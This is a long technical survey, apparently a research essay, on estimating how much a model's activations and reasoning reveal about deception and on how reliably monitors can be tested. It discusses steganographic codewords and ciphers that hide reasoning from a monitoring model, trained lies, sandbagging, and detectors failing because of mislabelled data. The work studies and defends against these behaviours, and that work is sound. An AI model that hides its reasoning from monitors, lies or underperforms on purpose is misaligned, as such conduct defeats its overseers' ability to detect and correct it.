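In the first probe example, the lies scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the honest answers scored 0.75, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. If these scores are treated as probabilities of a lie, the average log loss is 0.675 bits. Half the answers are lies, so H(Y) is 1 bit and the estimated usable information is about 0.33 bits. This is slightly less than the 0.36 bits from the three-band version of the same scores, because the band calculation used the true share of lies in each band, while log loss penalises inaccurate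 probabilities.

AUROC ignores that kind of error. A probe that gave every lie a score of 0.99 and every honest answer 0.90 would have a perfect AUROC, but its log loss would be 1.67 bits, worse than always answering 50%. The estimated usable information would be negative, even though the true value can't be below zero. Recalibrating the probe with a better constant and scale would bring its log loss close to zero.

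The restriction to a class also makes the quantity easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the sampling error that depends on how complex the class is, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate from high-dimensional data.

### The value of a message to someone who can decode it

Log loss suits an overseer who wants probabilities, but most overseers have to make decisions. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues replace the logarithmic penalty with a utility function u(y, c), the value of decision c when the truth is y. Generalised usable information is the increase in the best expected utility when the decision-maker also sees Z:

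I^u_V(Z → Y | X) = max over d in V of E[u(Y, d[X, Z])] − max over d in V of E[u(Y, d[X])].

If V contains every possible decision rule, this equals additive g-leakage with u as the gain function. If V is restricted, a working monitor's saving is still a lower bound on an ideal observer's saving. But if that monitor was a transformer, an overseer who can run only linear probes can't rely on the same saving.

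Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues use the measure to detect steganography (hiding messages in ordinary-looking text). They compare a Receiver, which has the code, with a Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. When a model writes its own reasoning in code, that same model is the Receiver. The steganographic gap is the Receiver's gain from the message minus the Sentinel's.

Suppose the Receiver and the Sentinel each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 50% of the time without the reasoning. With the reasoning, the Receiver is right 90% of the time and the Sentinel 60%. Their gains are 40 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing the gap by the Receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, which means that three quarters of the Receiver's benefit is unavailable to the Sentinel. Unlike older tests for steganography, this one doesn't need a sample of reasoning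 known to contain no hidden messages.

In the main test with trained codes, models tracked whether a coin showed heads or tails after a series of flips. The researchers trained one version to reason plainly, one to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and one to use "East" and "West" as well. They then paired the versions as Receiver and Sentinel:

| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
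| Plain | Plain | 0.01 |
| Two codewords | Plain | 0.70 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |
| Four codewords | Plain | 0.92 |

The gap was largest when the Sentinel had none of the four codewords. But the number of missing codewords doesn't determine the gap. In each of the two middle rows, the Sentinel lacked two codewords, yet the gap was more than twice as large in one row as in the other.

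The result therefore depends on which model serves as the Sentinel, and general ability is a poor guide to choosing one. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than Sentinels based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because they were more similar to the model using the cipher. Giving a Sentinel more time to reason also reduced the gap in the coin task.

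The normalised gap also depends on how well the Sentinel predicts before reading anything. In a test on loan applications, both models predicted the decision correctly 88% of the time after reading a summary, but the gap was −1 because the Sentinel had gained twice as much from the summary as the Receiver had. A positive gap can also mean only that the Sentinel is weak. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues recommend comparing Sentinels of different ability, since a gap that persists with capable ones is better evidence of a hidden code.

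The choice of question matters as much as the choice of Sentinel. Rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, leaves numbers unchanged. When the researchers applied it to reasoning about mathematics, the gap stayed near zero for predicting the answer but rose sharply for detecting remarks about being tested, because those remarks consist of words.

These experiments cover only text. An equivalent experiment on activations would compare how much a model's later layers gain from an activation vector with how much a probe gains from it. The later layers' gain would be difficult to measure, because those layers use the vector to produce the next token, not to answer the overseer's question about Y.

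### Can a reader check a description of activations?

A natural-language autoencoder is a pair of models trained together. One writes an English description of an activation vector, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction points in nearly the same direction as the original. A false claim in the description does not reduce the reward if it leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

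In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï used the reconstructing model as a stand-in for a human monitor. The model turned each of two candidate descriptions into a vector, and the description whose vector was closer to the real activation counted as the monitor's choice. For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared the original description with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The original was closer in all 320 comparisons.

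Denamganaï then had another model change a single claim in the original, for instance by replacing "trademark" with "copyright", and kept only the edits that a separate judge model confirmed had changed the meaning. The original now won only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the 95% confidence interval ran from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

Changes in wording affected the reader's reconstruction error more than changes in truth did. A false claim increased the error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. Another conversation's description increased it by almost 24 degrees. The reader could therefore use the activation to identify the conversation, but barely to check a claim. An accuracy of 60.2% on a choice between two equally likely options amounts to about 0.03 bits out of a possible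 1.

Unlike a human monitor, the stand-in could compare each candidate with the real activation and had trained alongside the model that wrote the descriptions. Its failure despite these advantages is a reason not to trust individual details in such descriptions. But the test covered only one released pair of models, and it altered only claims that a reader could check against the conversation, not claims about a model's plans or intentions. It also assumed that the original descriptions were true. If an original was wrong about the altered detail, preferring the edited version would not be a mistake.

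### Reasoning that never becomes text

Some models reason in a series of vectors instead of written steps, which takes less compute but leaves a text monitor no reasoning to read. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested how well different monitors work in this case. They gave small models, all based on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, questions with a hint that contained the correct answer. The monitor had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer. As in the experiment by Oldfield and colleagues, an ideal observer could have determined this by running the model again without the hint, so the test compares how easily different monitors can extract this information from different inputs.

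The researchers compared models that answered directly, models that wrote out their reasoning, and two kinds that reasoned in vectors, CODI and SIM-CoT. They trained text monitors on whatever text each model produced, and probes on the activations at the answer. On the original datasets, the probes did best for most tasks and models. The table gives average AUROCs on datasets that the monitors had not trained on:

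| Model | Mathematics: text monitor | Mathematics: probe | Question answering: text monitor | Question answering: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The probes lost little on the new dataset in mathematics, but in question answering the probe on SIM-CoT fell by 0.25, to just above chance. A measurement of usable information applies only to the population of answers it was made on, and a probe that works well on that population may fail on another.

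Written reasoning helped text monitors most in mathematics, where it often contradicted the answer. When a model had relied on the hint, its answer disagreed with the last calculated step 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. The corresponding gap was smaller in question answering, at 26% compared with 7%, because a model can write plausible support for almost any option. To check this explanation, Ferreira and colleagues forced a mismatch in the hint-reliant cases by replacing the reasoning with reasoning from other questions chosen at random, and the text monitor's average AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

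The researchers also tried translating the reasoning vectors into text. In mathematics, the logit lens, which finds the tokens closest to a vector, made text monitors as effective as they were with written reasoning. It didn't help in question answering, where it produced mostly unreadable fragments. SIM-CoT comes with a decoder trained to write out each step, but using the decoder didn't improve monitoring in either task. In question answering, the decoder turned every vector into a phrase beginning with "People".

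These results all come from one model with a billion parameters, which the researchers had trained to rely on hints. They are good evidence that some monitors can still work when a model's reasoning is no longer readable, but weak evidence about how large models would behave.

### What a stronger reader might find

A low value of usable information for one class of monitors does not rule out a high value for a stronger class. In the example where a lie makes two numbers differ, linear probes find no information about the lie, but a tiny network finds all of it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) makes a similar point about comparing representations: two that look different to a rigid observer may be equivalent for a more flexible one. Enlarging the class can only lower H_V(Y | A), so a probe's result is a lower bound on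 what larger classes could achieve.

This would be a serious defect in a privacy guarantee, because a defender can't choose the attacker. But overseers choose their monitors, so the natural class for them is the monitors they have the resources to train and run. A low value is a good reason to expect those monitors to detect little, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to detect.

A high value can also mislead. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves all of its input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Since activations almost always determine the text, a large probe's success might show only that the probe itself has learned to detect lies. This matters if the overseer wants to know whether the model internally represents its answer as a lie, but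 not if the overseer only wants to detect lies in cases like those tested.

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from ELMo's activations, then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained identical probes to predict those. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. The difference in accuracy between the real task and the control is the probe's selectivity:

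| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it was far better at memorising. Accuracy and selectivity also gave different rankings of ELMo's layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0).

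A control task rules out only the shortcut that its random labels imitate, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Low selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that turns a language model itself into the probe scored 74.5% on random word labels, only about 20 points below its score on parts of speech. This small gap made it the least selective probe, although the researchers' other tests had indicated the opposite. They question the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. A representation that makes each word easy to identify also makes the random labels easier to learn.

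If researchers suspect that a probe relies on a shortcut, they can design a control to test for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether inserting a vector from a model's reasoning into another run will help the model recover the correct answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognising position alone. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on real labels shuffled among vectors from the same position. At the layers they focused on, all 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

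A similar control would help test whether a deception probe has learned which subjects a model lies about. The tester would shuffle the "lie" and "honest" labels among answers on the same subject, which preserves each subject's share of lies but breaks any other link between the answers and lying. If a probe trained on the shuffled labels scored almost as well as the original, the original's success could come from recognising subjects.

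## Can leakage about intent be estimated from data?

Calculating leakage requires probabilities, such as how often particular activations accompany a lie, and nobody knows these for a real model. A tester has to estimate them from a sample of answers, each with its activations and a label for whether it is a lie. The estimates may be unreliable because the sample is too small or some labels are wrong. Privacy researchers have worked out in detail what can be concluded from a sample, but they rarely have to worry about wrong labels, because they choose the secrets in their own experiments.

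### Estimating an unknown channel

The obvious way to estimate leakage is to run the system many times on known secrets and count how often each output follows each secret. The counts give no information about outputs missing from the sample, so the sample has to cover nearly all the outputs. Counting doesn't work for activations, because different texts almost always produce different vectors, so nearly every new vector will be missing from the sample.

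*F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) adds a similarity-based method for estimating the Bayes risk, which is the error rate of an ideal observer with one guess. Together with the base rates, the Bayes risk determines the min-entropy leakage. For each new output, a nearest-neighbour rule finds the most similar output in the sample and predicts the secret that produced it. A variant takes a vote among the *k* most similar outputs. The rule's error rate on held-out examples serves as the estimate of the Bayes risk. In a simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, where similar outputs usually came from the same secret, counting needed 35,016 examples to converge and the nearest-neighbour rule needed 333.

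If *k* grows with the sample, but more slowly, the voting rule's error rate approaches the Bayes risk even when the outputs are continuous, as activations nearly are. This guarantee holds only in the limit. Cherubin and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee a good estimate from a sample of a given size. By the No Free Lunch theorem, every learning method does only as well as random guessing on unseen outputs, averaged over all possible systems.

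Researchers constructed a system in which an estimate can make a complete leak look like almost no leak. It has two secrets and 10,000 outputs, and neighbouring outputs always come from opposite secrets. Each output reveals the secret, so the Bayes risk is zero. After 1,000 examples, however, counting would still have an error rate of about 45%, and the voting rule did worse than guessing over a range of sample sizes.

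Romanelli, Palamidessi and colleagues extend this approach to g-leakage by turning the estimation into an ordinary classification problem. They copy each training example in proportion to the gain from each possible decision. Suppose again that catching a deceptive answer is worth 50, leaving an honest one alone is worth 1, and mistakes are worth nothing. Each deceptive answer then becomes 50 examples labeled "raise the alarm", and each honest answer becomes one example labeled "let it pass". If 100 of 10,000 answers are deceptive, they contribute 5,000 examples and the honest answers contribute 9,900. A standard classifier trained on these examples learns when an alarm is worthwhile, and its average gain on fresh data is the estimate.

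Their guarantees do specify sample sizes, assuming finitely many outputs and decision rules. Suppose that a correct decision gains 1 and a mistake gains 0. By their formula, 935 fresh examples are enough to measure a given rule's average gain to within 0.05 with 97.5% confidence. The number needed to find a rule whose gain is within 0.05 of the best grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. For linear probes with 4,096 weights of 16 bits each, the formula gives about 38 million training examples. Romanelli and colleagues say that their bounds are generally loose, and their method did much better in experiments. Still, measuring how well one probe works takes far less data than proving that no other probe would work much better.

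### When the secret is a whole plan

A lower bound on mutual information would tell an overseer that the activations carry at least so much about a hidden property. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that such bounds can't be large. Consider any method that turns N examples into a number of nats and that, whatever the underlying distribution, overstates the mutual information at most 1% of the time. If N is at least 50, then with a probability of at least 96% the number is no higher than

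2 ln N + 5.

The proof relies on how little a sample shows about rare values:

1. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable. A lower bound on mutual information is therefore also a lower bound on entropy, and it is enough to show that the latter must be small.
2. Take a distribution with a vast number of possible values. Construct a simpler one that keeps the commonest values and spreads the remaining probability evenly over a limited number of rare ones, so that there are 2kN² values in all, where k is a constant. Its entropy is at most ln(2kN²).
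3. By the same arithmetic as the birthday problem, a sample of N examples from either distribution will probably contain no rare value twice. Judging by how often values repeat, the two samples look alike.
4. The method must report a small number for the simpler distribution, so it will report a small number for the original too. Setting k to about 34 gives the theorem.

The theorem hardly matters for a yes-or-no property, because information about the property can't exceed 1 bit, and the theorem allows a bound of up to 18 bits even with 50 examples.

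Leakage about the content of a plan is harder to estimate. Suppose that a model's hidden plan has 20 steps, each equally likely to be any of 1,000 actions, so that the plan contains about 199 bits. With a million examples, no method of this kind can certify more than about 47 bits, even if the activations reveal the whole plan. Certifying all of it would take nearly 10²⁹ examples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the mutual information.

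More sophisticated estimators are subject to the same limit. McAllester and Stratos found a mistake in the proof for MINE, a neural-network estimator whose designers had claimed it needed a far smaller sample. They suggest estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. In their experiments, this gave realistic estimates when the amount of information was large. But the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound, so an overseer could not rely on it in a safety argument.

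The limit applies only to methods that have to work for every distribution. A tester who plants the secret knows its distribution, so doesn't need such a method. Suppose the tester draws the 20-step plans at random, gives them to a model, and finds that a monitor recovers the whole plan 90% of the time. Because the tester knows that the plans contain 199 bits, Fano's inequality implies that the activations carry at least about 179 bits about them. The only uncertainty in this bound comes from estimating the 90%, and a few hundred trials would make it small. If the model had devised the plan itself, the monitor's accuracy would not guarantee such a bound, because nobody would know how many plans the model might have chosen from.

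### Why a sample can't show that nothing is hidden

An overseer might instead want assurance that the activations contain almost no information about deception, so no monitor could detect it. This requires an upper bound on the leakage, which a sample of activations can't provide.

If no activation vector appears twice in a sample, the sample can look the same whether the activations carry no information about lying or a full bit. Suppose a new coin toss decides whether each answer is a lie, regardless of the activations, so that they carry no information about lying. Now suppose instead that a single coin toss for each possible activation vector permanently decides whether that vector goes with lies or honest answers, so that the activations carry a full bit. In both cases, the sample looks like a list of vectors with random labels. A method that is reliable in the second case must allow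 for a leak of 1 bit, so it must also allow for 1 bit in the first case, where there is no leak.

Running the same prompt repeatedly would distinguish the worlds, but only for that prompt. Cherubin and colleagues cite a result by Boreale and Paolini that, without substantial prior knowledge about a system's outputs, no estimator does better than trying every input. They also note that for continuous outputs, no method of estimating leakage can provide confidence intervals without stronger assumptions. A particular monitor's error rate can have a confidence interval, but that error rate is only an upper bound on the ideal observer's.

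A case from passport security shows the risk of assuming there is no leak because a test didn't find one. Chips in some European passports took slightly longer to reject a replayed message if they had received the original, so an attacker could track the holder. Researchers added a delay to hide the difference and tested whether any leak remained. On two of four sets of timing data, an existing tool found no evidence of one. Cherubin and colleagues trained classifiers on those two sets, and they identified the passport 51% and 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only about 1,000 examples, 51% could easily be luck, but 54% is less likely to be.

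For a limited class of monitors, such as linear probes on one layer, an overseer with enough data can show that none would do much better than the best one found so far. This puts an upper limit on usable information for that class. An upper limit for all monitors requires knowledge of the mechanism itself, like the knowledge privacy engineers have of the noise they add to protect a secret.

### A secret that nobody sets

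In a typical leakage experiment, the tester picks the secret, often by tossing a coin, and feeds it to the system. A tester cannot set a language model's intention in this way. A developer can instruct a model to deceive, or train it on deceptive answers, and record having done so, but can only infer what the model then believes or intends.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the main obstacle to progress in detecting deception is a lack of examples that researchers can confidently label as strategic deception. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

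Some deceptive behaviour is only a reflex. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs to go out, and then plays in the garden, may just have learned that whining opens the door. To find out whether it means to mislead its owner, we would have to see what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Intent is harder to judge in a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities and penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which could be deliberate concealment or just a habit of phrasing.

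Roleplay can also make a model's intent unclear. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model is a secret service agent who must tell the president whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its ramrod posture and unblinking gaze. The answer would count as dishonest under MASK, although the model seems to have been writing fiction. When researchers asked Gemini who had most likely written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher.

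A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very difficult to make Gemini say otherwise. But after the MASK prompts, telling it to stop roleplaying nearly always worked. If Gemini has come to believe that it is Qwen, its answer is a mistake, but a tester who compares that answer with Gemini's usual one would label it a lie.

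Smith and colleagues also consider ways around these problems. A tester could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intention, as the FIBS criteria do. Examples are then easier to find, but reflexes, roleplay and changeable beliefs cause the same problems. Relying on the model's written reasoning works well when the model states that it means to deceive, but this method misclassifies every unstated deception as honest. A tester could also train a model to hold a particular belief, but would still have to check that it does. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents, whose actions can contradict what they say.

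Checking what a model believes can be circular. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that proving what a lying model believes is itself a kind of lie detection. A test set is therefore limited to lies that some method can already expose, and these may be easier to detect than the rest.

Asking the model directly does not solve the problem, because its answers can include false confessions. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a popular base for model organisms, about four hidden behaviours it had not been trained to have, and 17.5% to 20% of its answers were confessions. The rate was at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

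### How Liars' Bench labels lies

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, is a collection of lies and honest answers from four open models in seven settings. Like FIBS, it sidesteps intent by asking only whether the model believes what it says. Four of the settings show how much the labels still depend on inference:

| Setting | What the tester knows | What a "lie" label assumes |
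|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | The system prompt told the model to deceive | The model did not treat this as a game or a part to play |
| Soft trigger | Training taught the model to answer wrongly after certain phrases, such as a formal greeting | The model still knew the right answer when it gave the wrong one |
| Gender secret | Training taught the model to treat the user as a man or a woman, and to deny knowing which | The model held that belief while denying it |
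| Harm pressure | The model answered correctly when the question was neutral and incorrectly when the context was harmful | The model knew the answer and did not just change its guess |

Cooney and colleagues report that activation probes and classifiers based on output probabilities both had near-chance balanced accuracy (the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers) in many of the settings. These detectors are poor if the labels are right, but if the models in some settings had only learned a reflex, there was no lie to detect in those settings.

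Cooney and colleagues checked the labels in the harm-pressure setting, which uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. A model trained to answer without refusing disagreed with the answer key on about 30% of the questions, mostly because the official answer was wrong. In the samples from Llama 3.3 70B, this checking model disagreed with the key for 13% of the answers labeled honest and 34% of those labeled lies. A wrong key makes it more likely that Llama changed its answer because it was unsure, not because it was lying. The label could still be right, since a lie depends on what the model believes, and Llama had chosen the official answer when the question was neutral. Cooney and colleagues say they don't know how much these errors affect published results.

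They tried to do better with 13 model organisms, including the seven that Hollinsworth and colleagues later used. They kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief, and they also tested whether the model applied the belief in unfamiliar tasks. For example, they asked a model that supposedly believed the user was a woman to translate an account of a trip to the bakery into French, where the verb forms depend on the speaker's gender. On average, the versions of Qwen 3.5 27B with this kind of secret applied the belief in 60% of these tests, and the versions of Qwen 3.6 27B in 78%. The Liars' Bench model trained to believe that the user was male did so in 49%.

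Even with better labels, the detectors did badly. A standard linear probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 when prompts induced the lies, but only 0.52 on the organisms. A probe that read the model's answer to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Poor thresholds were part of the reason. The linear probe's AUROC on the organisms was still 0.75, so it ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, even though its threshold hardly separated the two.

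A later attempt to collect realistic lies shows how often labels can be wrong. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models a neutral question, applied pressure, and counted a contradiction as a possible lie. GPT-5, given the right answers, then reviewed the cases and changed about a quarter of the labels. It changed 46% of the labels for one kind of flattery, in which a model judges a message differently when told that it wrote the message itself. GPT-5 was also an imperfect judge, agreeing with a human annotator on about 80% of 65 examples.

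Hopkins and colleagues trained detectors on these labels. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds. One of their explanations is that some examples were wrongly labelled as lies, because the prompt had changed the model's beliefs. A detector trained on such examples would learn to detect the change of context, and would score well on test data with the same labelling error.

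### How wrong labels change the estimate

Suppose that a test set contains 1,000 deceptive answers and 1,000 honest ones, and that a monitor flags 50% of the deceptive answers and 5% of the honest ones. Now flip 10% of the labels in each class at random. The answers with the label "deceptive" are 90% deceptive and 10% honest, so the monitor appears to flag

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 5% = 45.5%

of deceptive answers. By the same reasoning, it appears to flag 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5% of honest ones. The estimated information in its verdicts falls from 0.21 bits to 0.13.

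The damage is much worse when deception is rare. In a set of 10,000 answers of which 100 are deceptive, flipping 10% of the labels leaves 90 deceptive answers with the right label and adds 990 honest ones to them:

| | True rate | Apparent rate, half deceptive | Apparent rate, 1% deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers flagged | 50% | 45.5% | 8.8% |
| Honest answers flagged | 5% | 9.5% | 5.1% |

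With the rarer deception, a useful monitor looks nearly worthless because of the labels alone.

Random labeling errors can make a monitor look worse but not better, which is the safer mistake for an overseer. As long as the errors depend on nothing about the answer except whether it is really deceptive, the data-processing inequality ensures that the monitor's verdict carries no more information about the label than about the truth. If the tester knows how often the labels are wrong, the true rates can also be calculated with simple algebra.

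Label errors that coincide with the monitor's own mistakes have the opposite effect. In the balanced set, 200 labels (10%) might again be wrong, but this time because the labeller missed 150 of the deceptive answers that the monitor also missed, and labelled as deceptive the 50 honest answers that the monitor flagged. Now 900 answers are labelled deceptive, and the monitor flags 550 of them, or 61%. It flags none of the 1,100 answers labelled honest. The monitor therefore appears to have no false alarms, and its verdicts appear to carry 0.41 bits, twice the true value.

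Such agreement is likely when the labeller and the monitor rely on the same evidence. Cooney and colleagues also tested a language model that read an organism's written reasoning and judged whether the organism was lying. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, well above that of the probes. But the researchers had used the same reasoning to decide which lies to include, so the test excluded lies that the reasoning didn't reveal, which would probably have fooled the judge. They acknowledge that this explains part of the judge's lead.

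Accurate labels can also coincide with something irrelevant. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, tested whether lie detectors that classify a model's text could detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The detectors had learned to recognise which model wrote the text, so they caught 89% of cases when the test mixed answers from different models but only 2% when the deceptive and honest answers came from the same model.

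A tester can reduce the risk of shared mistakes by basing the labels on evidence that the monitor can't use. The French translations, for example, came from separate conversations and showed the model's belief about the user's gender even though no one had asked about it. A detector that reads only the later denial has no access to them, so whatever misleads the detector is less likely to have misled the labeller too.

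## What does membership inference teach about testing a monitor?

Even with correct labels, a monitor can score well on a test by recognising the wrong thing, as the lie detectors did when they learned to tell models apart. Similarly, published membership inference attacks on large models scored well on tests that a simple word counter could pass. Researchers have since developed stricter ways to score a detector, and some argue that no score could prove that a model was trained on particular data.

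### The game and the ratio test

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) developed the attack in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. One of their datasets recorded hospital discharges, where the mere fact that someone is in the training data is sensitive. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define the attack as a game:

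1. A challenger draws a training set from a larger population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. Heads means picking an example from the training set (a member), and tails means drawing a fresh one from the population (a non-member).
3. The attacker receives the example and can query the model and draw more data from the population.
4. The attacker guesses how the coin landed.

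The simplest attack uses the model's loss, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. Training lowers the loss on members, so the attacker guesses "member" whenever the loss is below a threshold. But a model also has a low loss on easy examples, whether or not it trained on them.

Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, corrects for this by finding out how each example behaves with and without training:

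1. Train many shadow models, which imitate the target model, on random samples of data. Half of them train on the example and half don't.
2. Record the probability p that each shadow model gives to the right answer, and convert it to φ = ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, the scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores of the models that trained on the example ("in") and another to the scores of those that didn't ("out").
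4. Compute φ for the target model and compare how well the two distributions explain it:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out),

where N is the height of the fitted curve at φ.

Suppose φ is 4 for some image, so the target model gives the right label a probability of about 98%. For an unusual image, the shadow models' scores might average 5 when trained with the image and 2 when trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The ratio is then about 4.5 in favour of membership. For an easy image, the averages might be 6 and 5, with the same standard deviation. A score of 4 then gives a ratio of about 0.22, which is evidence against membership.

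The Neyman–Pearson lemma justifies using a ratio. Among all tests with a given false positive rate, the one that thresholds the likelihood ratio has the highest true positive rate. LiRA only approximates this test, because it reduces a whole model to one number and assumes it follows a normal distribution.

### Why the false positive rate has to be low

Carlini and colleagues object to scoring attacks by their average accuracy. They compare two attacks with the same average accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each user. Only the first does any real damage to privacy.

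Something similar happened with the simple loss attack on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. It was right about 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should have been the surest members, it was right only 48% of the time. Its accuracy came from recognising non-members. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, which changes the ranking of attacks:

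| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on an even mix | Members caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all images | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Classifier trained on shadow models' outputs | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Confident guesses about outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

Monitors need low false positive rates too, mainly because they read so much honest text. At a false positive rate of 1%, a million honest answers produce 10,000 false alarms. A low true positive rate can be acceptable in return if the overseer only wants to know whether a model deceives at all. If a monitor catches only 2% of lies but flags just 0.001% of honest answers, and its errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of catching at least one of 200 lies and only a 0.2% chance of flagging any of 200 honest answers. If a single missed lie could be disastrous, the overseer might do better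 to accept more false positives in order to catch more lies, depending on how much harm each kind of error does.

Measuring such low rates takes a large test. With 50 honest answers, a single false alarm is a rate of 2%, and a monitor with a true rate of 1% could easily produce none.

### LiRA under realistic conditions

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that earlier tests overstated how well the attack works. The target models were far more confident about their training data than about new data, a gap that good training practice largely prevents. Researchers set the threshold using the target model's own labelled data, which a real attacker wouldn't have. They also assumed that half of all candidates were members.

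Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256 models for each setting and used each one in turn as the target. These are their results on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the share of flagged images that really were members when only 1% of candidates were members and the threshold came from the other models:

| How the researchers trained the model | Accuracy on new images | Members caught at 0.1% false positives | Flags that were correct |
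|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original tests | 93.6% | 10.3% | 94.7% |
| With measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 66.5% |
| With those measures, from a pretrained model | 97.0% | 0.5% | 49.1% |

The threshold for the last column was supposed to keep false positives to 0.001%. In the middle row, the actual rate averaged 0.033%, more than 30 times as high, and varied widely between models. The flags were also hard to reproduce. Of the images LiRA flagged in at least one of 12 training runs with different random seeds, it flagged only 7.6% in all 12. The ranking of images from most to least exposed was much more stable, with an average correlation of about 0.83 between runs.

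Deception probes have had similar trouble with thresholds. A 2025 paper reported a linear probe with a true positive rate of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues tried to reproduce this, they found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across calibration answers, instead of from each answer's average score. Correcting this lowered the true positive rate to 73.2%. A threshold chosen on one model may also fail on another, so testers should choose it on one set of models and report the error rates on a different set.

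An overall false positive rate can be correct and still hide large differences between examples. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that using a single threshold for all examples produces different false positive rates for different examples. A monitor with an overall rate of 1% could raise almost no false alarms about cooking and many about politics.

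Jälkö and colleagues also found a bias in the shadow models. Researchers usually train them on random halves of one dataset, so the models resemble each other more than models trained on independent data would. This can cut the measured variance roughly in half and make members look easier to identify. With the variance halved, an example with a true AUROC of 0.84 would get an estimate of 0.92.

### From shadow models to model organisms

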